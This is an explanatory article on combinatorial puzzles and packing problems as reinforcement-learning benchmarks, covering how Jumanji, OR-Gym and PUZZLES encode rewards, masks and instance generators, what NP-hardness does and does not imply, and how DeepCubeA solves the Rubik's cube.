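# Combinatorial puzzles and packing problems as reinforcement-learning benchmarks: what they test and where they mislead

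## How does a puzzle or a packing problem become a reinforcement-learning task?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers test agents on video games, robot control and combinatorial problems, which have a finite but usually enormous number of possible answers, such as the arrangements of a Rubik's cube or the ways to load boxes into a container. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a common scoring rule, used to compare learning methods. Five problems come up often in this work.

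### The five problems

A Rubik's cube is a 3×3×3 block of small cubes with coloured stickers, and a move turns one slice of the block. The player starts with a scrambled cube and must return every face to a single colour. Sudoku starts with a few digits in a square grid. The player fills the empty cells so that every row, column and marked block contains each digit exactly once.

In bin packing, the solver has items of various sizes and a supply of equal bins. The classic aim is to fit all the items into as few bins as possible, though some benchmarks use a single container and aim to leave as little empty space in it as possible. In job-shop scheduling, each job is a sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a particular time. The solver schedules the operations to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes. In the knapsack problem, each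 item has a weight and a value, and the solver looks for the selection with the highest total value that stays within the bag's weight limit.

The cube and Sudoku have a yes-or-no goal, while the packing, scheduling and knapsack problems have a quality to optimise. A legal packing is easy to produce, so packings are judged on how good they are. Scores therefore mean different things. A 90 per cent success rate on Sudoku means that one puzzle in ten stayed unsolved, but a container that is 90 per cent full may be an excellent result or a poor one, depending on the boxes. The same puzzle or problem can also take either form, depending on the question. Finding the shortest solution of a cube is an optimisation problem, and asking whether a knapsack has a selection worth at least 11 is a yes-or-no question.

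### States, moves and rewards

To turn a problem into a learning task, a programmer writes an environment, a program that stores the problem's state and updates it when the agent moves. The state is everything about the current position that affects what can happen next, such as the colours on a cube or the contents of a bag. After each move, called an action, the environment returns the new state and a reward, which is a single number. One problem, such as one scrambled cube or one list of boxes, is an instance, and the procedure that produces instances is the generator. An episode is one attempt at an instance, from the starting state to a final one.

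The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from the start is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

so that γ = 1 gives the plain sum and γ = 0 leaves only the very next reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing a move in each state, and it may include chance. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the return that the policy will earn on average from that state onwards. Many learning methods estimate a value function, because a good estimate saves a great deal of work: the agent can compare the states one move ahead and need not play every continuation to the end.

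*Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a suite of 22 environments, formulates every problem this way, as a Markov decision process. Such a process has six parts: the states, the actions, the distribution of starting states, the rule that leads from one state to the next, the reward function and the discount factor. The generator fixes the distribution of starting states. In the five problems as described here, only the generator introduces chance, since the same move in the same state always has the same result. An agent may therefore know the rules perfectly and still fail to solve the problem.

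The suite encodes the five problems as follows.

| Problem | One move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | Choose a face, a depth and a direction of turn | 1 for solving the cube, otherwise 0 |
| Sudoku | Choose a cell and a digit | 1 for a correctly solved board, otherwise 0 |
| Bin packing (one container) | Choose an empty space and an item to put there | Share of the container's volume in use |
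| Job-shop scheduling | Choose a job for each machine | −1 for each time step until the schedule ends |
| Knapsack | Choose the next item | Value of the items in the bag |

The cube and Sudoku rewards are sparse, which means that the agent receives a reward only at the end or on success. The job-shop reward is dense, which means that the agent receives a reward at many or all steps. Each step subtracts one point, so the agent with the highest return also has the shortest schedule. For packing, InstaDeep, the company behind Jumanji, lets the designer choose between a dense version, which rewards each box as it goes in according to its share of the container's volume, and a sparse version, which gives the total share as a reward at the end.

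### A knapsack with four items

The textbook knapsack problem has no moves. In *OR-Gym*, a library of planning problems for reinforcement learning, Hubbs, Perez and colleagues (2020) write it as a formula: choose xᵢ = 0 or 1 for each item i to maximise Σvᵢxᵢ, subject to Σwᵢxᵢ ≤ W, where vᵢ is the item's value, wᵢ its weight and W the weight limit. A solver may settle all the xᵢ together, but a learning agent has to pick items one at a time. In their version the agent can never take an item out again, a restriction that comes from translating the problem into moves and is not in the original.

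Suppose the bag can hold a weight of 10 and there are four items. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 8, B weighs 5 and is worth 6, C weighs 5 and is worth 5, and D weighs 3 and is worth 2. The rules can follow InstaDeep's *Knapskack Environment*. The state consists of all the weights and values, a record of what is already in the bag, and an action mask, which lists the moves currently allowed. The episode ends when nothing more fits or when the agent makes an illegal choice, which earns 0.

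At the start every item fits, so the mask allows all four. If the agent packs B, the bag has room for 5 more, so the mask excludes A and allows C and D. If it then packs C, the bag is full and the episode ends. The dense reward is 6 for the first step and 5 for the second, while the sparse reward is 0 and then 11. With γ = 1, the return is 11 under both, which is the highest any selection can achieve.

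| Moves | Dense rewards | Return | Sparse rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 6, 5 | 11 | 0, 11 | 11 |
| A, then D | 8, 2 | 10 | 0, 10 | 10 |
| D, then C | 2, 5 | 7 | 0, 7 | 7 |
| A, then B (illegal) | 8, 0 | 8 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Taking A first gives the largest immediate reward, 8, but leaves room only for D, so the resulting state has a value of 2 and the total is 10. Taking B first leads to a state with a value of 5 and a total of 11, if the agent plays optimally from there. A value function accounts for this delayed consequence, which the immediate reward leaves out. The usual greedy rule, which takes items in order of value per unit of weight, also picks A first and finishes with 10 instead of 11, an optimality gap of 9 per cent.

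Discounting can give the worse bag a higher return under the dense reward. With γ = 0.5, A then D returns 8 + 1 = 9, while the better bag, B then C, returns 6 + 2.5 = 8.5. The sparse reward keeps the right order, with returns of 5 and 5.5. The two schemes differ even at γ = 1 after the illegal move in the last row, because the agent keeps its 8 points under the dense reward and loses everything under the sparse one.

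### What NP-hardness does and does not mean

Bonnet and colleagues place a set of "NP-hard" problems at the core of Jumanji. It is easy to read too much into this term. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP contains those in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For "is there a selection worth at least 11?", the evidence is the list of items, and checking it takes two additions and two comparisons. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

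Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. Most specialists expect that P and NP differ. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons for that belief, though neither is a proof: many people have tried and failed to find such an algorithm, and an algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026), on the same blog, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still listed the question as unsolved.

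No one has proved that NP-hard problems need exponential time, though popular accounts often say they do, and the best-known conjecture behind that claim has been refuted. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses contain three variables each. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, and Anthropic published its own proof. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) points out that this does not settle P versus NP, because the new running time is still more than polynomial.

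The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes what one may claim about packing and knapsack benchmarks, but it doesn't make them easier to solve. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it brings no improvement for Subset Sum, the knapsack problem in which each item's value equals its weight. The best algorithms for Subset Sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory.

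A second misreading, which matters more for benchmarks, is to apply NP-hardness to a puzzle of a single size. NP-hardness describes the worst cases in a family of problems that grows without limit, so it has no bearing on any one size. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete*, Demaine, Eisenstat and Rudoy (2017) proved their result for the whole family of n×n×n cubes and for the question of whether a given cube can be solved in at most k moves. Demaine, Demaine and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Solving Rubik's Cubes*, call the standard 3×3×3 cube a "constant-size puzzle" and report that a computation of about 35 processor-years had established in 2010 that its worst scramble needs exactly 20 moves. Even at this fixed size, a table with just the first move of every shortest solution would fill about 8 exabytes.

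The same 2011 paper gives an efficient method for solving an n×n×n cube of any size, though not necessarily in the fewest moves. The number of moves grows in proportion to n²/log n. So the difficulty established by the 2017 theorem is in finding the *shortest* solution, which an agent doesn't need to do if it gets a reward of 1 for any solved cube.

Knapsack problems are also hard as a family, but a particular instance can be easy. Jumanji's standard version has 50 items with random weights between 0 and 1 and a weight limit of 12.5. There are 2⁵⁰ possible selections, more than a quadrillion, but Hubbs and colleagues note that dynamic programming solves knapsacks in "pseudo-polynomial" time. The method fills a table with one row per item and one column per unit of capacity. Each cell holds the best value attainable with the items so far and that much room. With weights rounded to hundredths,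 the table has 50 × 1,250 = 62,500 cells, which a laptop can fill easily. This does not contradict the NP-hardness of knapsacks in general, because the work grows with the numerical value of the weight limit rather than its number of digits.

### What a score is supposed to measure

These tasks appeal to researchers for practical reasons. The rules are exact, so two laboratories can run the same task. Researchers can also choose the size, such as 20 items or 200, or a cube with one more layer. A generator can usually supply as many new instances as training needs, although Jumanji's Sudoku draws on a stored database of puzzles. Yes-or-no goals are easy to check. A simple program can confirm that a Sudoku solution is correct, but confirming that a knapsack solution is the best possible generally takes a separate solver. Jumanji's bin packing avoids this difficulty because its generator cuts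 a full container into boxes, so a perfect packing always exists.

In *PUZZLES*, a benchmark of 40 logic puzzles, Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2024) call algorithmic reasoning "a fundamental cognitive ability" and consider logic puzzles ideal for testing it. They argue that a person who has found the method for a small puzzle can apply it to a large one, so an agent that trains on small instances and then solves larger ones has probably learned the method too. Puzzles of the same size can also differ in difficulty. An easy Sudoku can be solved by looking for cells with only one possible digit, while a hard one may require following chains of linked cells.

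A score doesn't necessarily reflect an agent's ability, because the mask and the reward also affect it. In the four-item knapsack, a policy that picks at random among the moves the mask allows earns 9.2 on average, or 84 per cent of the optimum. Without the mask, the same policy sometimes picks an illegal item and ends the episode, and its average falls to 7.5 under the dense reward and 4.5 under the sparse one. The items, bag and policy are the same in all three cases, yet the score ranges from 41 to 84 per cent of the optimum. If a trained agent scores 90 per cent on such a task, we can't tell from that score alone how much of it is due to the agent.

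## How are the main benchmark suites built?

The designers of a benchmark suite choose each task's mask, reward and generator to suit the suite's purpose. OR-Gym (2020) turns industrial planning problems into learning tasks. Jumanji (2023) provides environments that run fast on GPUs and similar hardware. PUZZLES (2024) tests whether an agent can learn a puzzle's logic.

### Three suites and their aims

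OR-Gym is a library of reinforcement-learning tasks from operations research (OR), the mathematical study of planning, transport and stock-keeping. It covers knapsacks, bin packing, supply chains, delivery routes and investment portfolios, and it uses the programming interface of OpenAI's Gym, which reinforcement-learning researchers already knew. Hubbs and colleagues, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the chemical company Dow, wanted to bring researchers from the two fields together. Operations researchers seldom write their problems as Markov decision processes, and reinforcement-learning researchers had plenty of games to train on but few tasks of industrial use.

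Only some of these problems inherently involve decisions over time. In OR-Gym's binary and bounded knapsack problems, the agent sees the full list of items before it begins. The binary version has one copy of each item, while the bounded version may have several. In the online knapsack, items arrive one at a time at random, and the agent must accept or reject each one before it sees the next.

The library's virtual-machine task also requires decisions over time. Every 20 minutes of a simulated day, the agent assigns a new virtual machine (a software computer that shares real hardware with others) to one of 50 physical machines. An assignment that overloads the processor or the memory ends the episode with a large penalty, unless the designer switches on an action mask that blocks such assignments. The demand figures come from 30 days of records at Microsoft's Azure data centres.

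For the problems they test, Hubbs and colleagues also supply a simple heuristic and an optimisation model for Gurobi, a commercial solver, so users can check whether a learned policy does better than these methods. On the binary and bounded knapsacks, the learned policy did worse than the heuristic.

Bonnet and colleagues designed Jumanji mainly for speed. In many older setups, the environment runs on an ordinary processor and the neural network on a graphics chip (GPU), so data has to travel between the two after every move. Jumanji's environments are written in JAX, a numerical library that compiles Python code for GPUs and for Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs). Each environment is a pure function: it takes a state and an action, returns the next state, and stores nothing between calls. JAX can therefore compile the environment, the agent and the learning update into one program and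 run thousands of copies in parallel on the chip. On Connector, a wiring puzzle, an agent took about 12 hours on 8 TPU cores to reach 92 per cent of the best possible score, and about an hour and a half on 128 cores.

Running many copies at once also wastes some work, because the chip has to execute the same instructions for all of them. If one agent turns the top of its cube and another turns the left side, the program computes all 18 possible turns for every cube and keeps the one each agent chose.

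The 22 environments include 11 routing tasks, 5 packing tasks and 6 logic games. These categories are loose, since job-shop scheduling and Tetris count as packing and Pac-Man counts as routing.

PUZZLES uses puzzles from a free collection by the programmer Simon Tatham. Estermann and colleagues connected his original C code to Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. The puzzles have deterministic rules, and a player can solve nearly all of them by deduction alone. The agent sees either the puzzle's internal state as numbers or a picture of the screen, and users can write their own reward rules.

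For most of these puzzles, the number of possible actions stays the same at every size. The agent moves a cursor to a square and enters something there, so it doesn't need a separate action for each square. This makes size extrapolation possible for a network with a fixed list of outputs, but it also makes episodes longer, since filling a single square can take several moves. Most of the puzzles end only when the agent solves them, so an episode with a bad policy could run forever. PUZZLES therefore has an option to stop an episode when states start to repeat, and Estermann and colleagues limited every attempt in their tests to 10,000 steps.

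Another suite, the *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (listed in the software index Ecosyste.ms), replaces the numbers on a sliding puzzle's tiles with pieces of an image. A designer can make the images more varied, and so harder to interpret, without changing the puzzle's rules. Jumanji and PUZZLES instead let the user make the problem itself larger or harder.

### Six Jumanji environments

The Jumanji paper describes each environment in a few lines. InstaDeep's documentation adds the current defaults and any alternative reward.

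| Environment | Observation | One action | Default instance | Reward rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubiksCube | Sticker colours, step count | A face, a depth and a direction of turn | 3×3×3 cube, scrambled from the solved state; limit of 200 steps | 1 if the cube is solved, otherwise 0 |
| SlidingTilePuzzle | Grid, position of the empty square, mask, step count | Move the empty square up, right, down or left | 5×5 grid, shuffled from the solved state | Dense: +1 for each newly correct tile, −1 for each newly wrong one. Sparse: 1 on solving, otherwise 0 |
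| Sudoku | Board, mask | A row, a column and a digit | 9×9 puzzle from the "mixed" database | Sparse (default): 1 at the end if the board is valid, otherwise 0 |
| BinPack | Empty spaces, items, items already placed, mask | An empty space and an item | Up to 20 items cut from one container; up to 40 spaces | Dense (default): the item's share of the container's volume. Sparse: the total share at the end |
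| JobShop | Remaining operations with their machines and durations, current work of each machine, mask | For each machine, a job or a pause | 20 jobs, 10 machines, up to 8 operations per job, up to 6 time steps per operation | Dense: −1 per time step; −960 for an illegal action or if all machines are idle at once |
| Knapsack | Weights, values, packed items, mask | An item | 50 items, weights and values between 0 and 1, weight limit 12.5 | Dense (default): the item's value. Sparse: the total value at the end |

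InstaDeep's *RubiksCube* has no action mask because every turn is legal. A 3×3×3 cube has 18 actions, since each of its six faces can make a quarter turn either way or a half turn. A 4×4×4 cube has 36 because each turn can be made at two depths. For the sliding puzzle, the paper gives only the dense reward rule, and the sparse one appears in InstaDeep's *Sliding Tile Puzzle Environment*.

In *Sudoku* from InstaDeep's Jumanji suite, the action mask covers all 729 combinations of cell and digit and allows only valid digits in empty cells. The agent therefore doesn't have to do the most elementary part of the reasoning. A small Sudoku environment on PyPI, the Python package index, gives away much more. It locks a cell as soon as the agent enters the correct digit, but leaves wrong entries open to change. A policy that enters random digits can therefore finish easy boards eventually, and the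 package's description suggests the number of steps this takes as the baseline to beat. Jumanji's version gives the agent no such confirmation before the end of the episode.

In the bin-packing environment, the agent chooses an item and a space to put it in, but not an exact position or orientation. The spaces come from a list of "empty maximal spaces", which InstaDeep's *BinPack* defines as rectangular spaces that overlap no item and do not lie entirely inside another such space. With 40 spaces and 20 items, there are up to 800 possible pairs. An illegal pair ends the episode. InstaDeep's *BinPack Environment* specifies that the agent then receives zero for that move under the dense reward, or the share of the container filled so far under the sparse reward.

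Job-shop scheduling has by far the largest number of actions, because the agent directs ten machines at once and has 21 options for each (20 jobs and a pause). That makes 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, combinations before the mask removes the illegal ones. The environment splits the action into ten separate choices, one per machine. InstaDeep's *JobShop Environment* includes the pause partly because waiting can shorten the schedule, for example when a machine stays free for an urgent job about to arrive. The penalty of 960 is 20 × 8 × 6, the length of a schedule in which every job has the maximum number of operations, every operation takes the maximum time and no two overlap.

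### Where the instances come from

The simplest way to produce a puzzle is to start from the solved state. The cube generator applies a set number of random turns to a solved cube. Undoing them in reverse order solves the cube, so every instance has a solution. Putting the pieces in random places would not guarantee this, because only one in twelve of the possible ways to reassemble a cube can be solved by turning. The sliding-tile generator also starts from the solved position and makes random swaps.

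The number of scrambling turns is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest solution, because random turns can cancel each other out. Bonnet and colleagues treat the two as the same thing at one point. If the generator picks each turn independently from the 18 possible turns, then after two turns one cube in 18 is solved again and one in nine is a single turn away from it. About one in six cubes in a "two-turn" benchmark would therefore need fewer than two turns to solve.

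Sudoku puzzles are harder to generate on demand, because a proper Sudoku has exactly one solution and a generator would need a solver to confirm that. Jumanji avoids this step by drawing puzzles from a stored database, but the database is finite, so a designer who wants to test on unseen puzzles from the same distribution has to keep some out of training.

In Jumanji's Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The game's database has separate sets of levels for training and testing. InstaDeep lists 900,000 ordinary levels for training, 100,000 for validation (checking progress during development) and 1,000 for the final test, along with a medium set and 3,332 hard levels.

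For knapsacks, the generator draws the weight and the value of each item independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. That seems neutral, but it produces a particular kind of knapsack. Value has nothing to do with weight, so there are always plenty of light, valuable items. The 50 items weigh 25 on average, twice the limit. To see what a good bag looks like, suppose the agent takes every item whose value v is more than t times its weight w. For t up to 1, the average weight that this rule adds per item in the list is

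∫₀¹ w(1 − tw) dw = 1/2 − t/3.

The bag has room for a weight of 12.5/50 = 0.25 per available item, which gives t = 0.75. On average, this rule takes about 31 of the 50 items, with a total value of about 20.3 out of 25, or about four fifths of the value in half of the total weight. The rule is approximate because the weights in a real instance vary around the average, but a single threshold can settle much of the problem under this generator. If value were roughly proportional to weight, all the items would have similar value-to-weight ratios and a threshold would help little.

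The bin packing generator also starts from a solution, a full container. It splits the container at random into up to 20 blocks and gives the agent their dimensions but not their original positions. Putting every block back where it was earns the maximum score of 100 per cent.

A two-dimensional example shows the construction, starting with a container 10 wide and 6 high. A vertical cut gives one piece of 4×6 and one of 6×6, and a horizontal cut through the second piece gives 6×2 and 6×4. The three pieces have areas of 24, 12 and 24, which add up to the container's 60. An agent that places only the 6×2 and 6×4 pieces scores 60 per cent, 40 points below the known optimum.

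Real orders rarely fill a container exactly. Suppose a customer buys two 7×4 boxes for the same container. Their combined area is 56, or 93 per cent of the space, but they do not fit side by side or stacked, and turning them on their side makes them too tall. The best packing contains one box and scores 47 per cent, which would be a poor result on a container that the generator had cut up.

An agent trained only on cut-up containers never encounters an order with this much unavoidable waste. Jumanji's bin packing also has a generator that reads items from a file, so a company could load its own orders, but the company would then need a solver to find the best possible score.

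Choosing a generator takes judgement because combinatorial problems have "no canonical instance distribution", as Bonnet and colleagues put it. Every game of chess begins from the same position, but there is no standard knapsack or order of boxes. Jumanji therefore keeps the generator separate from the rules, so a researcher can replace it without changing the moves or the rewards. Bonnet and colleagues did this when they trained a route-planning agent on four kinds of map. However, "Jumanji's knapsack" doesn't fully specify a test, because two laboratories may use the same rules with quite different items.

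### One name, several versions

To keep results comparable, Jumanji gives each standard configuration a name and a version number, such as Snake-v1. The maintainers raise the number when a change might affect learning results. Some environments also have an easier standard configuration. RubiksCube-partly-scrambled-v0 starts closer to the solution than RubiksCube-v0, and Sudoku-very-easy-v0 uses simpler puzzles than Sudoku-v0.

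By October 2026, Bonnet and colleagues had released version 1.1.2 of the suite and listed 24 environments, having added Level-Based Foraging and Search and Rescue since the paper appeared. EnvPool, a separate library, now offers C++ versions of all 26 standard configurations from release 1.1.1, so the suite, which was written for accelerator chips, also has an implementation for ordinary processors.

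Errors in an environment can affect scores too. According to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, a mistake with number types broke training on FlatPack, a two-dimensional packing task, in version 1.0.0, the release that accompanied the paper's publication at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024. The maintainers had earlier corrected faulty action masks in the number game 2048 and in the maze. A wrong mask can forbid a good move or allow an illegal one, and the agent's score then drops because of a fault in the environment. Anyone who compares a new result with an old one therefore needs the library version as well as the task name.

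### What the baseline experiment can rank

Bonnet and colleagues trained agents on all 22 environments with one learning method, advantage actor-critic (A2C). An actor-critic network has two outputs: the actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the value of the current state. After a batch of moves, the method compares the rewards that the agent actually collected with the critic's estimate. The difference is the advantage A. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

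loss = −A log π(a|s) + c₁A² − c₂H(π),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the actor gave to action a in state s, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. The first term makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The second term corrects the critic's estimates. In the third, H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices, so this term keeps the agent from settling on one action too early.

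Each agent was trained three times with different random seeds, and the plots show the median and the range. The agents were compared with a random baseline, which picks uniformly among the valid moves, and with the optimum where it could be determined. For bin packing, the optimum follows from the generator. For the knapsack and two of the routing tasks, it comes from an earlier paper. The trained agents did better than the random baseline but fell short of the optimum in most environments.

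According to the main text, the tests used default configurations, but an appendix shows that the agents trained on the partly scrambled cube and the very easy Sudoku. The cube and Sudoku curves therefore don't show how A2C performs on a fully scrambled cube or on the mixed Sudoku database in the table above.

Bonnet and colleagues also gave the agents different networks, designed around the symmetries of each task. The order of a knapsack's items doesn't affect the problem, but 50 items have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, and no agent could learn from examples that they are all equivalent. The knapsack network therefore has this equivalence built in. The Sudoku network similarly treats the digits as interchangeable labels. The cube's network is an exception and receives the stickers as one long list. Bonnet and colleagues think a design that respects the cube's symmetries would probably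 do better, but say it isn't obvious how to build one.

Such an experiment can show, for each environment, that learning took place and how much room for improvement is left. It can also serve as a reference point for another algorithm. The networks are public and work with any actor-critic method, so a researcher can keep the network, the version and the amount of training fixed and change only the learning rule. If a new method also uses its own network, a higher score could be due to either the learning rule or the network.

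The results do not rank the environments by difficulty, because training time ranged from 10 minutes for the knapsack to 48 hours for FlatPack, and a weak result on the cube may reflect the plain network as much as the puzzle. They also don't show that A2C is a good general problem-solver, because the experiment trained a separate agent for each task, with a network that people had adapted to that task. Nor can they rank algorithms, since only one was tested. Beating these agents is no great achievement in itself, because the maintainers now present them as examples that are "only meant to serve as inspiration".

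Three seeds are also few for a close comparison. Suppose a new method is as good as A2C and a researcher runs each of them three times. When the six results are sorted from best to worst, there are 20 equally likely ways they can be split between the two methods, and in two of them one method takes all three top places. This would therefore happen by chance one time in ten, or in about two of 22 environments on average.

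Estermann and colleagues compared several algorithms on the same puzzles. They trained each with five seeds, mostly at the default settings of a standard software library, and tested every trained policy on 1,000 random episodes. Hubbs and colleagues instead used one algorithm, PPO, with the same small network for every problem, and compared it with classical solvers. Their results can show where that agent trails a heuristic, but not whether a network that treats the items as a set, like Jumanji's, would have closed the gap.

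## What does solving the Rubik's cube show about a learning agent?

An agent will almost never solve a Rubik's cube by making random moves. The 3×3×3 cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and in the usual formulation only the solved one earns a reward. From a thorough scramble, random play within Jumanji's limit of 200 moves would succeed roughly once in 2 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so a method such as A2C would have practically no rewards to learn from.

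DeepCube (2018) and DeepCubeA (2019), two systems from the University of California, Irvine, avoided this problem by starting their training from the solved cube. Both allow only quarter turns, which gives the agent 12 moves to choose from. The hardest positions are then 26 moves from solved, rather than the 20 when a half turn counts as one move.

### Training backwards from the solved cube

*Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCube. Its training positions came from applying random turns to a solved cube, so some were only a turn or two from the reward. For each position, the program tried all 12 turns and used the current network to estimate the results. The best result became the training target for the position's value, and the turn that led to it became the target for the policy. To solve a cube, DeepCube used the trained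 network in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores turns that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried.

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) presented the successor, DeepCubeA, in *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*. Its network has a single output, J(s), an estimate of how many turns separate position s from the solved cube. This is a value function with the sign reversed, because each turn adds 1 to a total that the agent tries to minimize.

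1. Apply k random turns to a solved cube, with k drawn uniformly from 1 to 30.
2. Try each of the 12 turns from the resulting position s, and let the network estimate the distance to the goal from each neighbouring position.
3. Calculate a new estimate, J′(s) = min over a of [1 + J(next state)], where J is 0 for the solved cube.
4. Adjust the network so that J(s) moves closer to J′(s).

Suppose a cube is two turns from solved and the untrained network gives its best neighbour an estimate of 7. The cube's new estimate is then 1 + 7 = 8, when it should be 2. A cube one turn from solved has the goal as a neighbour, so its new estimate is 1 + 0 = 1, which is correct. Once the network has learned that value, the cube two turns away gets 1 + 1 = 2, and correct values gradually spread outwards. This works because about one training cube in 30 is a single turn from the goal, compared with only 12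 of all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions.

The targets depend on the network's own estimates, which can make training unstable, so Agostinelli and colleagues calculated J′ with a frozen copy of the network and replaced the copy only when the training error fell below 0.05. Training took 36 hours on eight GPUs and covered 10 billion positions. The network saw at most one in four billion of the cube's positions, so it can't have memorised the cube.

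### Weighted A* search

With a perfect J, the agent could simply turn to the neighbour with the lowest value every time. The learned J contains errors, so DeepCubeA searches. It keeps a list of the positions it has reached and explores those with the lowest

f = λg + h,

where g is the number of turns made so far, h is the network's estimate of the turns still to go, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

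The weight λ determines how strongly the search favors short solutions. For example, suppose one position is 10 turns from the start with an estimated 8 to go, and another is 4 turns from the start with an estimated 12 to go. With λ = 1, the scores are 18 and 16, so the search explores the second position, which has the shorter estimated solution. With λ = 0.6, the value DeepCubeA uses for the cube, the scores are 14 and 14.4, so the search explores the first position, which seems closer to the goal. With a lower λ, the search usually finds a solution sooner, but the solution is longer.

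With λ = 1 this is ordinary A* search, which is certain to find a shortest path if h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining distance. DeepCubeA's network is not admissible, since it overestimated the distance on about a third of 100,000 test positions, though seldom by more than one turn. DeepCubeA also explores 10,000 positions at a time, because a GPU can evaluate them in parallel. Agostinelli and colleagues chose λ and the number of positions explored at once by trying several combinations on 100 cubes separate from the test set.

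### DeepCubeA beside classical solvers

The test set consisted of 1,000 cubes with between 1,000 and 10,000 random turns each. DeepCubeA solved all of them, and 60.3 per cent of its solutions were as short as possible. Another 36.4 per cent were two turns too long and the remaining 3.3 per cent were four turns too long. (The excess is always even, because each quarter turn switches the corners between an even and an odd permutation.)

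Agostinelli and colleagues could tell which solutions were shortest only because a classical solver had found the optimum for each cube. Such solvers use pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified puzzle. One table might cover just the eight corner pieces. Solving the corners can't take more moves than solving the whole cube, so the table never overestimates the distance. The solver in this comparison, by Tomas Rokicki, combines large tables with group theory, the mathematics of the cube's moves. Agostinelli and colleagues also ran their own program and Rokicki's on three known positions at the maximum distance of 26 moves.

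| Test | Solver | Average length | Average time | Positions generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random cubes | DeepCubeA | 21.50 | 24.2 s | 6.6 million |
| 1,000 random cubes | Optimal solver | 20.67 | 2.2 s | 2.1 million |
| Three hardest cubes | DeepCubeA | 26 | 18.8 s | 5.3 million |
| Three hardest cubes | Optimal solver | 26 | 13,561 s | 24 billion |

On random cubes, the optimal solver was 11 times as fast as DeepCubeA, even though DeepCubeA had four GPUs. The optimal solver also generated fewer positions and always found a shortest solution. DeepCubeA was much faster on the three hardest cubes, taking under 19 seconds while the optimal solver took almost four hours, but these are only three of the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions.

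Agostinelli and colleagues warn that "a direct comparison cannot be made", since the optimal solver guarantees a shortest solution and DeepCubeA does not. This guarantee explains much of the time the optimal solver takes on the hardest cubes, because it can stop only when it has ruled out every shorter solution, whereas DeepCubeA stops when its search reaches the goal. DeepCubeA has a clear advantage in memory, since its network takes up 0.06 GB and the optimal solver's tables take up 182 GB.

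Someone who only wants a reasonably short solution doesn't need the optimal solver. Kociemba's two-stage algorithm, a classical method, first brings the cube into a restricted set of positions and then solves it from there. McAleer and colleagues compared it with DeepCube on 640 scrambled cubes. Both solved every cube, but Kociemba's solver took less than a second for each and DeepCube took a median of 10 minutes. DeepCube's solution was at least as short in 55 per cent of cases. Its successor, DeepCubeA, takes an average of 24 seconds, which is much faster than DeepCube but still slower than Kociemba's solver.

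### Separating the network, the search and the rules

DeepCubeA's perfect solve rate comes from a trained network, a large search and some facts about the puzzle that its designers built in. One experiment by Agostinelli and colleagues helps to isolate the network's contribution. They kept the weighted A* search but replaced the network's estimates with those from an older set of pattern databases. With the network, the search found shorter solutions, generated fewer positions and ran much faster. This shows that the network learned something useful about distances on the cube. It doesn't show that the network beats the best pattern databases, because the older set takes up 4.67 GB and is far weaker than the 182 GB set.

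They also trained a network of the same design on exact distances to the solved state, computed by an optimal solver. This network estimated distances more accurately than DeepCubeA's for cubes scrambled with 20 or more turns, but it was worse at solving cubes scrambled with fewer turns when paired with only a simple greedy search. DeepCubeA's training, which never used exact distances, was therefore about as useful for solving cubes as training on an optimal solver's distances.

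DeepCubeA also relied heavily on search, generating 6.6 million positions to find a typical solution of 21 or 22 turns. Konen (2022), in *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the contribution of search with a much smaller learner, which adds up values from tables of small sticker patterns. On cubes scrambled with 13 turns, the same trained agent solved 16 per cent without search and 48 per cent with Monte Carlo tree search. Attempting 200 cubes took half a second without search and 390 seconds with 800 search iterations per move.

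Konen then told the agent which positions are equivalent. If you swap the colours of a cube consistently, the solution stays the same, and most positions have 24 such versions. Using these versions in training and testing raised the solve rates by another 10 to 20 per cent, but the agent still could not reliably solve cubes scrambled with more than 15 turns.

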